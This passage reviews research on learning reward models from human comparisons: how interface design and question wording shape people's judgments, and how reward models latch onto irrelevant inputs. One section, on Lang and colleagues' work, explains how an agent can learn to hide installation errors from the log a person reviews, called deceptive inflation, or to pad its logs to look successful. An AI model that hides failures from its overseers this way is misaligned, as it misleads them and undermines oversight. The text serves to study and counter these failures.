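$$\text{partial return} = \sum_t r_t, \qquad \text{regret} = V^*(s_0) - \Big(\sum_t r_t + V^*(s_{\text{end}})\Big),$$

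where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and $V^*(s)$ is the highest total reward an agent can collect from state $s$ onwards.

Suppose a delivery van loses 1 point per move and gains 1 point per coin and 50 points for reaching its destination, which is five moves away. It can collect each coin only once. On one path, the van makes three moves away from the destination and collects two coins. On the other, it makes three moves straight towards the destination.

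| | Coin path | Direct path |
|---|---|---|
| Partial return | −3 + 2 = −1 | −3 |
| Best score still available | 50 − 8 = 42 | 50 − 2 = 48 |
| Best possible final score | 41 | 45 |
| Regret | 45 − 41 = 4 | 45 − 45 = 0 |

The coin path has the higher partial return, but the direct path has the lower regret. With the usual formula, people who judge by partial return would choose the coin path about 88% of the time, and people who judge by regret about 2%. An algorithm that assumes partial return would therefore misinterpret the choices of people who judge by regret. In Breakout, someone is judging by regret if they mark down a clip because the paddle is moving the wrong way, even though the ball hasn't been lost yet.

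### Numbers, training and wording

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues used a similar delivery game on a grid. Participants first learned the scoring rules by driving the van. The interface then showed them two paths, usually three moves each, and asked which was better. The researchers discarded "can't tell" answers. The learning algorithm received only people's choices, not the scoring rules.

In the first experiment, one group saw each path's score. A second group saw each path's regret (labelled "opportunity cost") and the two best possible scores used to calculate it. A control group saw only the paths. Nobody told participants to use the numbers.

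In the second experiment, participants learned to calculate one of the two quantities and practised on 18 pairs, 12 of them with feedback. They then judged 50 new pairs with no numbers on screen. The question they answered also named the rule, as in "which path has the highest score so far?", so the result combines the effects of training and wording. In a follow-up, people trained on the delivery game and were then tested on a space game with different rewards.

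The third experiment changed only the question. The control group read "Which path do you prefer?", the partial-return group read "Which path has better immediate outcomes?", and the regret group read "Which path reflects better decision-making?"

The table shows how often people's answers matched the intended rule. It also shows whether training reward models on those answers, using the same rule, led to near-optimal driving more often than training them on the control group's answers. The paper plots the driving results as curves and summarises them only in words and symbols.

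| Change to the interface | Intended rule | People (changed / control) | Answers matching the rule (control → changed) | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers on screen | Partial return | 39 / 42 | 48.6% → 75.3% | Better |
| Numbers on screen | Regret | 43 / 42 | 55.9% → 75.8% | Better |
| Training | Partial return | 10 / 10 | 53.7% → 75.5% | Worse |
| Training | Regret | 10 / 10 | 68.8% → 75.4% | Better |
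| Training, then a new game | Partial return | 10 / 10 | 60.0% → 86.3% | Better |
| Training, then a new game | Regret | 10 / 10 | 72.9% → 72.6% | Better |
| New question | Partial return | 9 / 9 | 54.8% → 65.2% | Better |
| New question | Regret | 9 / 9 | 69.9% → 68.7% | Better |

Showing the numbers on screen raised agreement with the intended rule by 20 to 27 percentage points. Rewording the question had a significant effect only for partial return, where agreement rose by 10 points. With nine people per group, a few unusual participants could account for much of that rise. The main tests compare individual answers, although each person gave 35 to 50 of them, so the reported p-values are probably too small.

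Exclusions make the training experiment's result more uncertain. The researchers removed 9 of 19 people from the control group but only 1 of 11 from the regret group, for misunderstanding the game or not paying attention, so the remaining groups may have differed in more than their training.

Training people to use partial return made their answers fit the rule much better but led to worse driving. The researchers suspected that their pairs lacked the information this rule requires. If both paths have three moves, adding 2 points to the reward for every move raises both totals by 6 and leaves every comparison unchanged. But it also turns a penalty of 1 point per move into a gain of 1, so the van can collect more reward by never arriving. Only pairs in which one path ends early can rule this out. When the researchers added 50 artificial comparisons of that kind, the learned rewards led to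 near-optimal driving more often.

In two rows of the table, the learned reward improved even though the answers matched the rule slightly less often, so a better match can't easily explain those improvements. Some may be due to chance.

A last follow-up added tunnels that sent the van to a random exit. A good decision could then turn out badly, so people could judge either the decision or where the van ended up. One new question, "Which path do you prefer to start with?", was meant to make people consider where the van ended up, but it significantly shifted their answers towards regret, which measures the quality of the decision. Designers therefore need to test a question's effect before relying on it.

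### Does this steer people's preferences?

If a number on the screen changes people's answers, the reward model may learn what the designer chose to display instead of what people want. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues reply that they try to change only how people turn their values into answers, not the values themselves. Someone who wants the van to arrive can sensibly say that the coin path scored more and that the direct path was the better decision. The algorithm has to account for whether the person was judging the score or the decision.

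The researchers also give two reasons to doubt that the changes simply taught people the scoring rules better. They had already removed people who didn't understand the rules. And if one group had understood the rules better, its answers should have fitted both partial return and regret better than the other groups' answers did. Instead, in the three main experiments, each group's answers fitted its own rule best.

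This is a good reply for the delivery game, where the researchers supplied the values. It is weaker when people bring their own values, because seeing a number such as HalfCheetah's forward speed might change those values. The experiments couldn't detect such a change, since everyone had learned the same scoring rules.

People also agreed with one rule less often than the other. On a scale from 1 to 7 for how often they agreed with the rule they had been taught, the regret group averaged 6.3 and the partial-return group 4.2. In every control group in the table, answers matched regret more often than partial return. An engineer could therefore use an algorithm that assumes regret instead of trying to change how people answer. However, the algorithm has to re-estimate the best achievable future reward each time the reward model changes.

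Even a plain screen can influence feedback. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite studies by Treiman and colleagues in which people changed their answers when they believed they were training a system, sometimes overriding their own judgment to teach it a norm. It seems reasonable to tell people clearly whether to judge the outcome or the decision, as long as the algorithm assumes they are judging the same thing. Displaying a quantity that the designer hopes people will value is harder to justify.

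### Inputs that don't affect people's answers

A reward model often receives inputs that people can't see, such as a robot's torques. If people's answers don't depend on an input, the model should learn to ignore it, but it may not.

Tien, He and colleagues (2022) tested this with simulated answers in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*. In Reacher, a two-joint robot arm has to touch a target. The true reward depends only on the distance to the target and the size of the torques, but the reward model also received the joint angles, joint speeds and target coordinates.

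After training on 52,326 comparisons, the reward model ranked 96.6% of new pairs correctly. But an agent trained on it folded its arm and spun very fast, and reached the target in only 10% of trials, compared with 83% for an agent trained on the true reward.

Joint speed and reward were slightly correlated in the recordings, so the model predicted slightly higher reward for faster movement. Suppose it added 0.01 points per step for each unit of speed. Among recordings with speeds up to 5, this adds at most 0.05 points per step and rarely changes which segment scores higher. But an agent that spins at a speed of 500 gets 5 points per step. Testing the model on more recordings of the same kind wouldn't reveal the problem, because none of them would show such fast spinning.

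Removing all the irrelevant inputs greatly improved the Reacher agent, and the more of them the researchers left in, the worse it did. The answers were simulated and didn't depend on these inputs, so the experiment didn't test hiding inputs from real people. But an input that people can't see causes the same problem for the algorithm, because their answers don't depend on it either.

*Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (Chen, Toyer and Shkurti, 2024) gives an example in which an agent carries a glass of water across a grid. The water ripples while the agent moves and becomes calm when the agent stops. If most recordings show the agent going straight to its goal and stopping there, calm water predicts success. A reward model can then learn to reward calm water, and the agent can earn that reward by stopping anywhere.

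Chen and colleagues' method chooses the recordings that should teach the model most and places each in a full ranking. For example, a recording of an agent that stops in the wrong place is useful because the water is calm but the agent has failed. The average score rose from 12.9 to 18.1 on a simple version of the task, and from 8.7 to 17.7 on a version with lava. Each figure is based on only five training runs, and Chen and colleagues describe the statistical evidence as not particularly strong.

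Mistakes in the answers make this confusion worse. Tien and colleagues simulated several kinds of imperfect rater, including one who reversed 10% of answers and one who was less reliable when two segments were close in value. The reward models still scored well on new pairs, but the agents trained on them did much worse. In one set of tests, the rater who was less reliable on close pairs mislabelled less than 3% of all pairs.

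Ibarz and colleagues found that it did little harm in most Atari games when 5% to 10% of the answers were wrong. One possible reason their result differs from that of Tien and colleagues is that they kept collecting comparisons as the agent's behaviour changed, so new answers could correct a reward model that had started to reward strange behaviour. Tien and colleagues collected all their comparisons before the agent began to train.

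### When the person sees more than the reward model

The reverse problem occurs when people can see something that the reward model doesn't receive. Tien and colleagues tested this with a robot that spoon-feeds a person. The simulated answers depended on whether the food reached the person's mouth. One reward model received information about the food and another didn't.

| Reward used to train the agent | Information about the food | Successful trials |
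|---|---|---|
| Learned from comparisons | Yes | 97.3% |
| Learned from comparisons | No | 4.0% |
| True reward | Not given to the agent | 99.0% |

Without information about the food, the reward model learned to give reward for bringing the spoon close to the mouth, and the robot spilled the food on the way. The last row shows that the agent itself didn't need this information, as long as its reward was right.

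The form of the information can matter too. In another task, a robot had to scratch an itch on someone's arm. The reward model received all the positions and forces needed to determine whether the robot had scratched the itch, but it still failed. Performance improved greatly when the researchers added one input that marked a successful scratch. If an interface marks collisions for the viewer, the designer could pass the same marks to the reward model.

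### How an agent can gain by looking good

Problems can also arise when the agent can affect what people see. In an example from Lang and colleagues, an agent has to install CUDA, software for running programs on graphics cards, and a person judges its work from a log. The agent can add an instruction to its command that discards error messages, so the log doesn't show that an installation has failed.

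Suppose the installation works half the time and is worth 10 points when it does. A failure with a visible error is worth −5. A hidden failure is worth −6 because it is harder to fix later, and skipping the installation is worth 0. When the log doesn't mention CUDA, the person thinks there is a 25% chance of a hidden failure and a 75% chance that the agent skipped the installation, so they value the log at 0.25 × (−6) + 0.75 × 0 = −1.5.

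| The agent's choice | True average value | Average value to the person |
|---|---|---|
| Install and show errors | 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−5) = 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Install and hide errors | 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−6) = 2 | 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−1.5) = 4.25 |
| Skip the installation | 0 | −1.5 |

Showing errors is the best choice, but hiding them looks best to the person giving feedback, so training on that person's answers teaches the agent to hide them. This would happen even if the person were fairly suspicious, because with these numbers hiding errors gets better feedback unless the person believes that more than five in six logs that show no errors hide a failure.

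Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation. They measure how much a person overestimates a run of behaviour by

$$E^+ = \max(0,\; G_{\text{obs}} - G),$$

where $G$ is its true value and $G_{\text{obs}}$ is the value the person expects from what they see. A hidden failure has $E^+ = -1.5 - (-6) = 4.5$. A policy shows deceptive inflation if it has both a higher average $E^+$ and a higher apparent value than the truly best policy. The robot hand that only appeared to grasp an object is another case.

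An agent can also waste effort proving that it did well, which Lang and colleagues call overjustification. In their second example, a successful installation normally leaves nothing in the log, and a suspicious person assumes the agent skipped it. The agent therefore learns to print a long, detailed log, even though the person would rather not read it. Similarly, if people gave a robot no credit for objects they hadn't clearly seen, it might learn to hold each object up to the camera before putting it away.

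"When Your AIs Deceive You" proves that if the same state always looks the same on screen, an agent that learns a worse policy from such feedback must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. In tests of the two installation examples with a simulated person, the agent's behaviour changed almost exactly where the theory predicted. Neither the proof nor the tests show how often these behaviours occur with real people.

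### Remedies and their costs

The designer could show more of what the agent did. In the installation example, printing the agent's commands would reveal that it had discarded the errors. But real logs can have thousands of lines, and few people would read them all. Lang and colleagues suggest combining many quick judgments from a limited view with a few slower ones from a full view. For example, if an ordinary answer takes 4.8 seconds and a full inspection takes 48, fully inspecting 5% of cases raises the average to about 7 seconds, or 45% more. They also suggest letting people ask the agent about things they can't see. That would help only if the agent answered truthfully, and nobody yet knows how to ensure this.

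Another remedy is to give the reward model only the information that people can see. This adds no viewing time and prevents the model from rewarding, for instance, a pattern of torques that happened to appear in the preferred clips. But if torques matter, the designer has to add a penalty by hand, like HalfCheetah's control cost, and decide how large it should be.

Removing inputs also doesn't stop an agent from exploiting the display. A reward model that uses only the log still gives a hidden failure −1.5, because that is how the person judged it. A reward model can also learn the wrong thing from an input that people do see. In the feeding task, the spoon usually approached from the front, so the reward model learned that moving it further in that direction was always good, and the agent moved the spoon past the mouth and behind the person's head. Tien and colleagues couldn't fix this by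 removing irrelevant inputs, because the spoon's position relative to the mouth was relevant.

A third possibility is to leave the display unchanged and model what people believe when they see it. If the model includes a person's belief that a silent log means a 25% chance of a hidden failure, the algorithm can account for that belief when interpreting their answers. Lang and colleagues tried this in four versions of their installation examples. Ordinary training never found the best policy, while training with the correct belief model found it in three versions, although they attributed one of those successes to luck.

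The fourth version failed because the answers didn't contain enough information. A successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent discarded errors. If the person thinks the two cases are equally likely and values the log at 10, the cases might be worth 10 each, or 60 and −40, because both pairs average 10. No number of comparisons can show which pair is right, and a reward model that gives 60 to the case where the agent discarded errors teaches it to discard them every time.

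The simulated person's beliefs were also known exactly. Real people's beliefs differ, and nobody forms a belief about every detail of a complex state. Lang and colleagues prove that small errors in the belief model cause only small errors in the learned values, provided the answers contain enough information to determine those values.

*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) represents a belief more simply, as a list of how strongly the person thinks each feature is present. If a person praises a robot because they believe it is holding a ball, the algorithm attributes the praise to "holding the ball" and not to the hand's actual position. The work is theoretical. An interface could sometimes ask people what they think happened, such as "Did the robot pick up the ball?" This gives people more to answer, but it measures a belief that the algorithm would otherwise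 have to infer.

### Can extra information overload or anchor people?

The delivery game gives some evidence on both risks. The regret group in the first experiment saw three numbers for each path, and the share of answers matching the rule still rose by 20 points. People seem able to handle a few well-explained numbers beside a still picture, but we can't infer from this how they would cope with six moving torque curves beside a video.

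Without the numbers, people found regret harder to work out than partial return. In the follow-up with two games, people rated how difficult it was to stay focused, from 1 (very easy) to 7 (very difficult). The regret group averaged 2.4 and the partial-return group 1.2. The regret group also rated their ability to work out their quantity at 4.6 out of 7, compared with 6.0 for the partial-return group. Both differences were significant. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues think the effort explains why training in regret didn't carry over to the new game. That is possible, but 2.4 is near the easy end of the scale, and the control group's answers already matched regret 73% of the time, which left less room for improvement.

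In Sun and colleagues' study, novices improved significantly only with guidance, even though they could all see the robot's action. So practice may be a better use of people's time than more information on the screen.

Anchoring means giving too much weight to a number because it is displayed. People in the first experiment followed the numbers without being told to, but the numbers were correct, so using them was sensible. The numbers also came from the true reward, which nobody has in a real project. An interface could print the reward model's estimate instead, but people who trusted it would confirm the model's mistakes. To measure anchoring, an experimenter could print a wrong score under some of the paths and count how often people changed their answers to match it.
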